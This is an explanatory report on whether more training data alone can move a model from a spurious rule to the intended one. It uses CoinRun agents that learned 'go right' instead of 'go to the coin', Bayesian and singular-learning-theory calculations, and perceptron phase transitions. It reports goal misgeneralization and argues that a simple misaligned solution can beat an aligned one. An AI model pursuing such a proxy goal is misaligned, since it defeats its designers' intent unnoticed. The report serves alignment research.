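# Can the amount of training data alone change which rule a model learns?

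## What would it mean for data quantity alone to change the learned rule?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and a set of examples usually fits more than one rule. The model may learn a different rule from the one its designers intended, and this can go unnoticed until it meets an input on which the two rules differ. Developers nonetheless rely on examples to make models behave well. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that most current methods for aligning AI with human intentions work by changing the training data. So it matters whether more data, with nothing else changed, can move a model from the wrong rule to the right one, and whether that change is gradual or sudden.

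The standard illustration is CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so the supply of training data is practically unlimited. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin, the agents still ran competently past the obstacles to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin on the way. During training, "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same case to explain how a model can draw a wrong general lesson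 from its training data.

"Go to the coin" is the *intended rule*, the one the designers want the model to follow on all inputs. "Go right" is a *spurious rule* (also called a "shortcut" or, for agents, a "proxy goal"), a different rule that agrees with the intended one on most or all training examples. A *disambiguating example* is a training example on which the two rules give different answers, such as a level with the coin on a ledge that an agent running right would miss. A level with the coin directly in the agent's path doesn't count, because running right also reaches the coin, so Langosco and colleagues had to work out how often an agent that ignores the coin would reach it by accident. The *disambiguating fraction*, *p*, is the share of training examples that are disambiguating, which was zero in the original training.

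Whether a correlation is "spurious" depends on what the model is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, which image classifiers often tell apart by the background. Using the background is a shortcut if the designers want to identify the bird, but correct if they want to identify the habitat. There are also always more than two candidate rules. The coin agents might have learned "go to the wall at the end" rather than "go right", so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it continued through. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. A claim about "the learned rule" is therefore a claim about behaviour on inputs where the named candidate rules give different outputs,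 and it can leave open what other parts of the network have learned.

### What counts as more data

With *p* at zero, extra levels supply no evidence between the rules, because both score perfectly on every one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training under it may produce an agent with the wrong goal. Once *p* is above zero, "more data" becomes an ambiguous phrase. Suppose that the designers have 100,000 levels and have moved the coin off the rightward path in 2% of them. They can double the number of disambiguating levels in three ways:

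| Change | Levels in all | Disambiguating levels | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| More examples of the same mixture | 200,000 | 4,000 | 2% |
| Larger disambiguating fraction, same total | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4% |
| Extra disambiguating levels on top of the old set | 102,000 | 4,000 | 3.9% |

Only the change to 200,000 levels alters quantity alone. The other two also alter the composition of the data, so if a model began following the coin after either of them, we could not conclude that quantity caused the switch.

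It is quite possible that the composition of training data matters and its quantity does not. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind. It calls a level distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can fall short, by more than a set amount, of the best reward attainable under the true goal. If the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction *p* of levels are distinguishing, an agent that pursues only the proxy goal can lose at most *p* on average, since it loses nothing on the other levels. Training that can stop at any policy within some margin of the best possible score can therefore stop at this agent if *p* is no larger than that margin. The argument depends on the distribution that the levels come from, not on the number of levels. The theorem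 shows that the usual training objective fails to rule out such an agent, but not that training will find it.

Designers can also add more distinct tasks. A new task can widen the range of things an agent pursues, as well as provide evidence about the existing candidate rules. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in small mazes, some with one goal object and some with two in succession. Agents whose training goals covered more distinct features later pursued a wider range of objects. Variety within a single task also changes the data's composition. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the training coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the resulting agent coped with coins placed anywhere.

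For data quantity alone to change the rule, the mixture of examples, the architecture (the form and size of the network) and the training procedure must all stay the same. Brown and Young show that changing the procedure can change the rule even when the data is the same. Across 108 agents, what an agent learned to value in its first stage of training persisted after the second, and when the two stages' goals shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could significantly change what the final agent pursued.

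In practice, it is hard to change only the quantity of data. Training on twice as many examples requires either twice as many updates or half as many passes over each example, so the experimenter has to choose which to keep constant. Agents add another complication because, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note, their actions partly determine what they see. An agent that always runs right gets little experience of coins elsewhere, even in levels that contain them. So even if the mixture of levels stays the same, the mixture of experience the agent learns from can change.

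### A setting in which the rule is known

Theorists avoid much of this trouble by studying artificial problems in which they know the right answer. *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) describes the most common kind, the *teacher-student model*. A teacher draws a hidden set of weights at random and uses them to label inputs. A student tries to recover the weights from the inputs and labels. In the oldest example, the perceptron, the teacher multiplies each of the *N* input numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs +1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise.

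In such a model, the effect of a given number of examples usually depends on how many weights they must determine. Ten thousand examples are plenty for a hundred weights but far too few for ten million. Theorists therefore work with the *sample ratio*, α, which is the number of training examples divided by the input dimension or the number of parameters. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues use α for the disambiguating fraction, which this report always calls *p*.) Theorists track the student's progress with an *overlap*, which measures how closely its weights align with the teacher's. When both sets of weights are scaled to unit length, an overlap of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the two are unrelated. Theorists can also build a spurious direction into the inputs and compute the student's overlap with it. The precise question about data quantity is then how the two overlaps change as α grows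 and everything else stays fixed.

### Jumps, onsets and fast smooth changes

The learned rule could change in three ways, and water can do all three. When water boils in an open pot at 100 °C, its density drops by a factor of about 1,600 as liquid turns to steam, with no stage in between. Physicists call this a *first-order transition*, in which the dominant state jumps at a critical value and both states exist on either side of it. Liquid water can survive above its boiling point, as in a very clean cup in a microwave oven, until a spoon sets it boiling violently. The liquid is then *metastable*, meaning it is no longer the best state available but can still trap the system. Past a limit called the *spinodal*, the metastable state no longer exists.

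If we seal a suitable amount of water in a strong vessel and heat it above 374 °C, it forms a single fluid. As it cools through that temperature, liquid and vapour begin to separate, and the difference between their densities grows from zero. This is a *continuous transition* because the difference appears at a definite temperature but does not jump. If we instead heat water while holding the pressure well above 218 atmospheres, it thins from something like a liquid into something like a vapour, perhaps quickly, but the change has no definite starting temperature. Zdeborová and Krzakala reserve "phase transition" for the first two cases and call a rapid but smooth change a cross-over.

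Replacing temperature with the sample ratio and density with the overlap turns these into three different answers to the question about rules. In a first-order transition, the student would jump from the spurious rule to the intended one at a critical α, though it might stay trapped in the spurious rule somewhat beyond that point. In a continuous transition, it would start to learn the intended rule at a critical α and improve from there. In a cross-over, performance would improve over a range of data quantities, with no critical amount.

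A finite system never truly jumps. Phase transitions are defined by kinks in a quantity that, at any finite size, is the logarithm of a sum of smooth exponential terms, and is therefore smooth. As a simplified example, suppose the odds in favour of the intended rule over the spurious one are exp(*N*(α − α<sub>c</sub>)), where *N* is the number of weights and α<sub>c</sub> is the critical ratio. With 100 weights, α has to rise by about 0.09 to move the odds from 1:100 to 100:1, while with a million weights, a rise of about 0.000009 is enough. The change becomes a true jump only when *N* is infinite. Since every real network is finite, a steep experimental curve may show a change that would become a jump in the infinite limit or just a fast cross-over, and telling them apart takes tests at several sizes.

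### Three senses of "adopting" a rule

Bayesian statistics offers one meaning for a model having switched rules. An ideal Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution, called the posterior, over all possible sets of weights. The posterior probability of each set is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that those weights gave to the observed data. The learner adopts a rule when the sets of weights that implement it together hold most of the posterior probability. This depends on both how many sets implement the rule and how closely they fit the data, so the rule adopted can depend on the number of examples even when the mixture stays the same.

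In a second sense, the learned rule is the one that globally minimises the training loss, the measure of error on the training examples. If the labels are correct and the network can express the intended rule, one disambiguating example is enough to give that rule a lower loss than the spurious one, so there is hardly a critical amount of data to look for. But a large network can also follow the spurious rule and memorise the exceptions without raising the training loss, in which case several rules share the lowest loss. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives this ability to memorise as a reason why networks with more parameters than they need are especially prone to shortcuts.

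In practice, developers use gradient descent, which starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the error. In the third sense, a model adopts the rule that this process reaches in the time allowed. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) states that practitioners search locally for a low loss on a fixed sample because exact Bayesian inference is computationally infeasible.

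The three senses can give three different answers for the same dataset. In the coin game with 2% of the coins moved, the intended rule has a lower training loss than "go right", as it would with even one moved coin. The posterior may still favour "go right" if many more weight settings implement it and it has made few errors so far. Gradient descent may settle into "go right" early, when that rule already earns nearly all the reward, and stay there after the posterior has shifted to the intended rule, much as superheated water stays liquid above its boiling point. *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) describes a related gap for a broad class of inference problems. In these problems, a suitable fast algorithm other than gradient descent matches the ideal learner except in the metastable region of a first-order transition, where researchers conjecture that no efficient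 algorithm does better.

Researchers still disagree about how far the Bayesian conclusion applies to gradient descent. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, find that long runs of gradient descent settle locally into something like a reweighted posterior, limited by which solutions the process can reach. That limit is the whole problem for a trapped learner. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, distinguish jumps in the posterior as the number of examples grows from sudden drops in the loss during a single training run. They conjecture that a posterior jump underlies each drop in the loss. Unless that holds generally, an abrupt improvement partway through training is poor evidence that more data would have had the same effect.

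Even the coin game is unsolved in the gradient-descent sense. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reduces it to one dimension, moves the coin in some fraction of the training episodes, and asks how likely a small trained network is to move right where the two rules disagree. For linear policies, a theorem shows that the answer depends on how the input encodes the game, not on the random starting weights. Levine lists the problem as open for networks of finite width, even width two, whatever fraction of episodes have a moved coin, including zero.

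## Why would an ideal learner switch rules as examples accumulate?

An ideal Bayesian learner can start out strongly favouring a spurious rule and still end up with the intended one, with no change in the mixture of its data. The arithmetic is easiest with only two candidate rules. By Bayes' theorem, each example multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities that the two rules gave to that example's label. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

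log odds of the intended rule = −*B* + (sum of the log ratios over all *n* examples)

*B* is the prior gap, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the spurious rule was than the intended rule at the start. Its unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. A gap of 20 nats means the spurious rule started out about 485 million times more probable. A gap of about this size would arise if a rule's prior probability halved with every extra bit needed to write it down, and the intended rule took 29 bits more than the spurious one.

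When both rules predict the same label, the ratio is 1 and the example adds nothing to the sum. Only disambiguating examples count. Suppose that there are two possible labels, that random noise flips 10% of them, and that both rules allow for this by giving a probability of 0.9 to the label they predict. On a disambiguating example, the label then matches the intended rule 90% of the time, which multiplies the odds by 9. The other 10% of the time it matches the spurious rule, which divides the odds by 9. The average gain per disambiguating example is therefore

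*g* = 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 0.8 ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats.

If a fraction *p* of the examples distinguish between the rules, the expected log odds after *n* examples are −*B* + *npg*, which cross zero at *n* = *B*/(*pg*). If *p* is 1% and the prior gap *B* is 20 nats, the learner switches near *n* = 1,140, after 11 or 12 distinguishing examples. If the gap is 2,000 nats, it switches near *n* = 114,000.

The learner waits to switch rules because the labels are noisy. If the labels were clean and the rules allowed for no errors, the first disambiguating example would eliminate the spurious rule. The calculation also assumes that the noise is random. If labellers were usually wrong on exactly the disambiguating examples, the odds would shift toward the spurious rule.

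In this formula, *n* and *p* appear only as the product *np*, the number of disambiguating examples. All three ways of doubling the disambiguating levels in the coin game would therefore have the same expected effect on the odds between two fixed rules. Increasing the amount of data alone can change which rule is learned, but only because a larger sample of the same mixture contains more disambiguating examples.

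### How sharp the switch is

The crossing point depends partly on chance, because a sample may contain more or fewer disambiguating examples than expected, and noise may flip an unusual number of their labels. At *p* = 1%, the contribution of a single example has a standard deviation of about 0.219 nats, so the total after *n* examples has a standard deviation of 0.219√*n*. With the 20-nat gap, this is 7.4 nats at the expected crossing. It takes 420 examples to contribute that much on average, so sampling typically moves the switch by about 37%. With the 2,000-nat gap, sampling moves the switch by ten times as many examples, but only 3.7% of the total.

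| | Prior gap of 20 nats | Prior gap of 2,000 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Disambiguating examples needed, on average | 11.4 | 1,138 |
| Examples needed in all, at *p* = 1% | 1,140 | 114,000 |
| Typical shift from random sampling | 420 (37%) | 4,200 (3.7%) |
| Examples that take the expected odds from 1:100 to 100:1 | 520 (46%) | 520 (0.46%) |

At this noise level, the relative shift is about 1.65/√*B*, and it hardly depends on *p* when *p* is small. A learner with a small prior gap can therefore switch at quite different dataset sizes in two samples from the same source. With the 20-nat gap, the learner would still favour the spurious rule in about one sample in four at 1,500 examples, well past the expected crossing. With the 2,000-nat gap, it would do so in almost no samples at 150,000 examples.

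A learner that averages its predictions over the posterior also goes through a period when it favors neither rule strongly. When the two rules are equally probable, it gives each label a probability of one half wherever they disagree. This period lasts for about the same number of examples regardless of the gap, so it makes up a smaller share of the total when the gap is large.

Under the same formula, the switch could become a true jump if the prior gap grows in proportion to the number of weights *N*, so that *B* = *bN*. If the number of examples is α*N*, where α is the sample ratio, the expected log odds are *N*(*pg*α − *b*). The critical ratio is therefore *b*/(*pg*), and the switch around it sharpens as *N* grows, as in the earlier simplified example. If the gap does not grow with the network, the switch does not sharpen in this way.

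### When no training example separates the rules

If *p* is zero, every log ratio is zero, so the log odds between two fixed rules stay at −*B* no matter how large *n* gets. In a neural network, however, a rule corresponds to a region of weight settings, some of which implement it only approximately. More data eliminates the poorer approximations. If it eliminates a larger share of one region than of another, the odds between the regions change, even when the best settings in each fit the data equally well.

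The *learning coefficient*, λ, measures how quickly this elimination proceeds. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, define it using the region of weight settings around a solution where the expected loss is within a small tolerance ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly as ε<sup>λ</sup>. For a loss of *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>, a round bowl, λ is 1, so a tolerance 10,000 times smaller leaves an area 10,000 times smaller. For *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>*w*<sub>2</sub><sup>4</sup>, λ is 1/4, and the same change in tolerance makes the area only 10 times smaller. Furman and Lau also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time we halve an already small error.

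When the loss around a minimum is shaped like an ordinary bowl, λ is half the number of weights. λ is usually smaller for neural networks because many changes to their weights don't change the output. For example, if all the weights leading out of a hidden unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value.

Training on *n* examples multiplies a setting's posterior weight, relative to the best setting, by about exp(−*nK*), where *K* is the difference in their expected loss. Only settings whose expected loss is within about 1/*n* of the best keep much weight, and their volume is proportional to *n*<sup>−λ</sup>. If two regions fit equally well, the odds in favour of the one with the smaller λ grow as *n* raised to the difference between the coefficients. With a difference of 2, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies the odds by 10,000. This growth is slow compared with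 the effect of disambiguating examples, which multiply the odds by a constant factor each time a fixed number of them is added.

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) work this out for a learner that infers a computer program from examples of its inputs and outputs, where the machine running the program has a small chance of misreading its code. Two programs that answer correctly on every input in the training distribution have exactly the same loss on every dataset, so with enough data the posterior increasingly favours the one with the smaller λ. The two may still differ on inputs the training distribution never produces, as "go right" and "go to the coin" do when *p* is zero. "Simple" here refers to how much misreading a program can tolerate, not how short it is. Murfet and Troiani show, for instance, that building error correction into a program puts an upper limit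 on its λ.

Levine points out that the theory does not rule out the learner settling on a shortcut that matches the intended rule's behaviour on the training distribution but fails outside it. Suppose the intended rule starts 5 nats ahead but has a learning coefficient 1 larger than the shortcut's. The shortcut then overtakes it after about e<sup>5</sup>, or 150, examples, and each further example from the same distribution widens the shortcut's lead on average.

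### Fit against complexity

In the more hopeful case, *p* is above zero and the intended rule fits better, but its region has the larger learning coefficient. The free energy puts both effects in one score. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a region's weight settings gave to the data, added up over the region in proportion to their prior probability. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability, and a difference of *x* nats means odds of e<sup>*x*</sup> to one. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, sets out the formula for large *n* that he derived:

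free energy ≈ *nL* + λ ln *n*

*L* is the loss per example of the best weights in the region, so *nL* is their total loss on the dataset. For the two noisy rules above, the difference in *L* is *pg*, or 0.0176 at *p* = 1%. The term λ ln *n* is minus the logarithm of the shrinking volume *n*<sup>−λ</sup>, and it measures how precisely the data constrains the region's weights. Theorists usually drop the remaining terms, which are a term in ln ln *n* and a roughly constant term that includes the prior. In the calculation with two fixed rules, that constant was the entire prior gap.

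*nL* grows in proportion to the number of examples, while λ ln *n* grows far more slowly, so the better-fitting region must eventually win. Until then, a simpler region can dominate despite its worse fit. If Δ*L* and Δλ are the differences in loss and in learning coefficient, the two regions draw level when *n*Δ*L* = Δλ ln *n*, or

*n*/ln *n* = Δλ/Δ*L*.

With a loss difference of 0.001 and a difference in λ of 10, the right-hand side is 10,000 and the critical dataset size is about 117,000. If each disambiguating example contributes 1.76 nats, this loss difference corresponds to one such example in about 1,760. The expected odds go from 1:100 to 100:1 as the dataset grows from about 112,000 to 122,000 examples. If the simpler region also had a constant prior advantage of 20 nats, the critical size would rise to about 138,000, so the constant can't always be ignored.

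Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this inequality to alignment, with a simple but misaligned solution in one region and a complex but aligned one in the other. They conclude that the misaligned solution can dominate at any realistic sample size below the crossing, even when the aligned one is the best possible fit to the training data. They suspect that this case is common, because human values contain many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a rough heuristic can match most of them with fewer effective parameters. This is a plausibility argument, since nobody has measured λ for two such solutions in a deployed model. Murfet and Troiani also expect that a wrong program with a small λ can beat a correct one at small to moderate *n*, though they warn that the dropped terms may matter a good deal for programs.

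The formula also applies to agents. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward that the agent earns. The critical number of episodes then satisfies the same equation, with the difference in regret in place of the difference in loss. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese can be anywhere in a fixed share of episodes and is in the top-left corner in the rest. "Head for the corner" loses reward only when the cheese is elsewhere, so its regret is proportional to the share of episodes in which the cheese can be anywhere, and the critical number falls as that share rises. The intended rule, "head for the cheese", also appears to be the more complex one here. Elliott and colleagues estimated λ at about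 28 for a policy that moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is, and found higher values for policies that respond to the cheese.

The prediction for agents is weaker than the one for ordinary prediction problems for two reasons. First, the theorem covers the best policies under fairly mild conditions, but for an inferior policy, such as heading for the corner, it needs a further condition that has to be checked case by case. Second, the learner's probabilities come from treating exp(−regret) as if it were a likelihood. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would leave λ unchanged but make the regret gap ten times larger, so the critical number of episodes depends on the choice of units.

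To predict a switch in a particular network, we would need the loss and the learning coefficient, λ, of both solutions. Furman and Lau tested a method that estimates λ by sampling weights around a solution and recording how much the loss rises on average. In deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, the estimates matched the known values in models of up to 100 million parameters. At the time, nobody had calculated the exact value for any deep nonlinear network, so they couldn't check the estimates for those networks in the same way. The crossing also depends on the difference between the two coefficients, which may be smaller than the error in either estimate. If both coefficients were near 10,000, a 1% error in one would be 100, ten times the difference of 10 in the example above.

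### A test in a network with 18 parameters

Chen and colleagues checked the prediction in a network small enough to calculate everything by hand. Their toy model of superposition takes six numbers as input, compresses them to two, and outputs an estimate of the original six. Only one of the six inputs is above zero at a time. Each input has two weights, which define an arrow in the plane, and an offset (or bias), so the model has 18 parameters. In good solutions, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. In the "5-gon", five evenly spaced arrows represent five of the inputs and the model ignores the sixth, while the "6-gon" represents all six.

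For each of these solutions, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of independent directions in which changing the parameters changes the loss. At the 6-gon, only rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss the same, so 17 of the 18 directions count and λ is 8.5. At the 5-gon, small changes to the sixth arrow's two weights and its offset also leave the loss the same, so 14 directions count and λ is 7. A variant of the 5-gon always outputs the average value of the sixth input. This improves the fit a little, but changing those three parameters then affects the loss again.

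| Solution | Learning coefficient λ | Loss | Constant from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.0687 | 3.62 |
| 5-gon that outputs the sixth input's average | 8.5 | 0.0618 | 3.63 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.0482 | 6.38 |

The constants reflect a prior that favours small weights, and the 6-gon needs larger weights. With all three columns in the formula, Chen and colleagues predicted that the posterior would move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at *n* = 601. Without the constants, the crossing would come at about 445. The formula also implies that the variant never leads, because it would overtake the plain 5-gon only at about 1,600 examples, long after the 6-gon has passed both. An intermediate solution can therefore be better than its predecessor at some dataset size without ever being the one an ideal learner adopts.

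To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew ten datasets at each size and sampled weights from each dataset's posterior, running six chains from random starting points. They sorted the samples by the shape of the arrows and the signs of the offsets. The change from 5-gons to 6-gons appeared between 600 and 700 examples, close to the predicted value.

This is good evidence that a formula derived for very large *n* can work at a few hundred examples, which theory alone could not settle. But it comes from one crossing in one tiny model, and Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the agreement below about 400 examples, where both the sorting and the formula become unreliable. They also had to assume that the prior supplies most of the constant. They call the change a jump, but it isn't very abrupt at this size. According to the formula, the odds between the two polygons go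 from 1:100 at about 340 examples to 100:1 at about 850.

### Why jumps make learning hard to check

Watanabe's review lists such jumps as one of three problems that neural networks pose for alignment. In a classical statistical model, more data narrows the posterior around a single best answer, so we can think of learning as a gradual gain in confidence. The posterior of a neural network can instead jump from one neighbourhood of weights to another as the sample grows, and Watanabe argues that this makes it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong. He does not expect large datasets to remove the problem, because even a huge sample is far from infinite relative to a deep network.

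In the example with a crossing at 117,000, the odds at 100,000 examples still favour the simpler region by more than three million to one. If that region implements the spurious rule, a developer who tests the learner at this point will find the spurious rule. The tests cannot show whether the learner would switch with another 17% of data or never switch at all.

The other two problems on Watanabe's list limit the obvious remedies. Many different weight settings can produce the same behaviour, so the weights have no fixed roles, and designers cannot tell from inspecting them whether the model has learned what was intended. For the same reason, designers cannot translate their knowledge of the task into a prior over weights, which would otherwise be a natural way to narrow the gap that the data has to overcome.

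Watanabe adds that the region with the lowest free energy does not always predict new data best. His formula for the expected error on new examples is approximately *L* + λ/*n*, plus a constant that is the same for every region. In the example, the more complex region therefore becomes the better predictor once *n* exceeds Δλ/Δ*L*, which is 10,000, but the posterior does not move there until *n* reaches about 117,000. Between those two values, a learner that follows Bayes' theorem exactly keeps nearly all its probability on the simpler region, although the more complex one would make better predictions on average.

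## When does a single-layer network jump from poor to perfect generalization?

A true jump requires the prior gap to grow in proportion to the number of weights. The simplest network where this happens is a perceptron whose *N* weights are each +1 or −1, which gives 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible students. A teacher of the same kind, with weights set by coin flips, labels random inputs. Physicists predicted around 1990 that the student's error drops suddenly to zero at a particular sample ratio, and mathematicians later proved the formula behind the prediction.

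The overlap *R* between student and teacher is the average, over all *N* positions, of the student's weight times the teacher's. A student with a share (1 + *R*)/2 of its weights right has overlap *R*, so three quarters right gives 0.5. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, turn this into an error rate with a geometric argument. Each perceptron splits the space of inputs along a flat boundary at right angles to its weight vector. If the two weight vectors are at an angle θ, the boundaries cross at the same angle, and the two networks disagree only on inputs in the two wedges between them. Random inputs favour no direction, so they land in the wedges with probability θ/π. Since *R* is the cosine of θ, the error on new inputs is

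ε(*R*) = (1/π) arccos *R*.

The error is 50% at an overlap of 0, 33% at 0.5, 14% at 0.9 and zero at 1. It falls most steeply as the overlap approaches 1. In a perceptron with 1,000 weights, a student with one wrong weight has an overlap of 0.998 but mislabels 2% of inputs.

### Counting students against errors

The jump is easiest to derive when training is very noisy. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) sets out the calculation, following Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992). It treats training as a random process that ends at any given student network with a probability proportional to exp(−β × number of training errors). Errors matter more as β grows and hardly matter when β is near zero. An ideal Bayesian learner would use the same expression if it assumed that random noise flips each label with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>β</sup>).

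In the high-noise limit, β shrinks toward zero while α grows, with their product βα held fixed. Each example then has little influence, but there are so many that the random variation in the sample averages out. A student with overlap *R* therefore makes close to α*N*ε(*R*) errors on the α*N* training examples.

The number of students with overlap *R* is the number of ways to choose which weights are wrong. For large *N* it is about e<sup>*NS*(*R*)</sup>, where *S* is the entropy. If *c* = (1 + *R*)/2 is the share of weights that the student has right, then

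*S*(*R*) = −*c* ln *c* − (1 − *c*) ln(1 − *c*).

The entropy is ln 2, or 0.693, at *R* = 0, where most students are, and zero at *R* = 1, where the only student is a copy of the teacher. Multiplying the number of students by the probability of each gives exp(−*NF*(*R*)), where

*F*(*R*) = βα ε(*R*) − *S*(*R*)

is the free energy per weight. The overlap with the lowest *F* has nearly all the probability when *N* is large.

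*F* always has a minimum at *R* = 1, where both terms are zero. A small step away, to *R* = 1 − δ, raises the error term in proportion to √δ. The entropy grows only in proportion to δ ln(1/δ), which is much smaller when δ is small, so *F* goes up. For small enough βα there is also a second minimum, at an overlap below 1. Setting the slope of *F* to zero gives

βα = π √(1 − *R*<sup>2</sup>) artanh *R*.

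The right-hand side rises from zero at *R* = 0 to a peak of 2.08 at *R* = 0.83 and then falls. When the left-hand side is below this peak, the equation has two solutions. The smaller one is the second minimum, usually called the poor phase, and the larger one is the top of the barrier between that minimum and perfect generalization.

| βα | Overlap in the poor phase | Error in the poor phase | Free energy of the poor phase, per weight |
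|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.32 | 39% | −0.24 |
| 1.69 | 0.58 | 30% | 0.00 |
| 1.90 | 0.67 | 26% | +0.06 |
| 2.08 | 0.83 | 19% | +0.10 |

The perfect solution has zero free energy at every βα, so it becomes the stable state at βα = 1.69, where the free energy of the poor phase rises above zero. An ideal learner's error then drops from 30% to zero. The poor phase remains metastable until βα = 2.08, the spinodal, where it disappears.

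With 1,000 weights, about e<sup>514</sup> students have the poor phase's overlap at the crossing. The single perfect student is as probable as all of them combined, because each is about e<sup>514</sup> times less probable. The calculation is the same as for two fixed rules, where the learner switched after *B*/(*pg*) examples. Here the prior gap *B* is *NS*(*R*), the disambiguating fraction *p* for a wrong student is its own error ε(*R*), and the gain *g* from each disambiguating example is β. The odds in favor of the perfect student go from 1:100 to 100:1 as βα rises by about 0.03 with 1,000 weights, and by about 0.00003 with a million.

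### Why the logarithm has to be averaged

Without noise, a student survives only if it reproduces every training label. The number of surviving students, *Z*, depends on the dataset. One way to estimate it is to average over all datasets. A student with error ε survives α*N* examples with probability (1 − ε)<sup>α*N*</sup>, so the expected number of survivors with overlap *R* is about exp(*N*[*S*(*R*) + α ln(1 − ε(*R*))]).

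Lyuu and Rivin showed in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that as *N* grows, the expected number of wrong survivors, summed over all overlaps, increases exponentially if α is at most 1.448 and shrinks toward zero if α is larger. When the expected number is close to zero, there is almost certainly no wrong survivor, so any method that fits all the training data will almost certainly find the teacher's exact weights.

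A large expected number doesn't prove the opposite, because a few unusual datasets can account for nearly all of it. Suppose each example leaves either 90% or 10% of the remaining students, with equal probability. On average half remain each time, so the expected share after 100 examples is 0.5<sup>100</sup>, about 10<sup>−30</sup>. In a typical sequence, half the factors are 0.9 and half are 0.1, so the share is 0.9<sup>50</sup> × 0.1<sup>50</sup> = 0.3<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>−52</sup>, which is smaller than the expected share by a factor of about 10<sup>22</sup>.

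Taking the logarithm of *Z* avoids this problem because it turns a product of many random factors into a sum of many random terms. That sum divided by *N* is nearly the same for almost every dataset. Theorists therefore need the average of ln *Z*, not the logarithm of the average of *Z*.

### The replica method

The average of a logarithm is hard to calculate directly, but the average of a whole-number power of *Z* is not. The two are connected because *Z<sup>k</sup>* is approximately 1 + *k* ln *Z* when *k* is close to zero, so

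average of ln *Z* = limit, as *k* goes to 0, of (average of *Z<sup>k</sup>* − 1)/*k*.

The replica method calculates the average of *Z<sup>k</sup>* for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, finds a formula in *k*, and lets *k* go to zero. Lucibello and Malatesta apply it to this perceptron in four steps.

*Z*<sup>2</sup> is the number of ordered pairs of students that both fit the same dataset, and *Z<sup>k</sup>* is the number of ordered lists of *k* such students. These *k* students are the copies, or replicas. Writing *Z<sup>k</sup>* this way lets us average over the data before summing over the choices of students. For any *k* students, we need the probability that they all agree with the teacher on one random input. Because the examples are independent, raising this probability to the power α*N* gives the probability that all *k* fit the whole dataset.

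The second step is to show that this probability depends only on how much the networks' weights overlap. Each network outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. When *N* is large, the sums for the teacher and the *k* students follow a joint normal distribution, and the correlation between any two of them equals the overlap of their weights. The probability therefore depends only on the overlap *r* of each student with the teacher and the overlap *q* of each pair of students. The students are independent for a fixed dataset, but averaging over datasets makes them dependent, since two similar students tend to pass or fail on the same examples.

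In the third step, we group the sets of *k* students by their overlaps. The number of sets in each group is exponential in *N*, and so is the probability that a set fits the data. When *N* is large, the group with the largest product of these two quantities makes up almost the entire total, so we can replace the sum over all 2<sup>*kN*</sup> choices with a search for the few overlaps that maximize the product.

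A formula with a separate overlap for every pair of copies only makes sense when *k* is a whole number, so it can't be used as *k* approaches zero. The fourth step is therefore to assume that all pairs have the same *q* and all copies have the same *r*, which is called replica symmetry. After that, *k* appears in the formula as an ordinary number that can approach zero.

Two of these steps need justification, because a formula found for whole numbers may be wrong near zero and replica symmetry can fail. Lucibello and Malatesta give an example in which labels chosen by coin flip replace the teacher's. Beyond α = 0.833, the symmetric formula gives a negative entropy, which would mean fewer than one surviving student. Still, mathematicians confirmed in 2024 that the value of α at which the entropy reaches zero is the correct limit on how many random labels the perceptron can fit.

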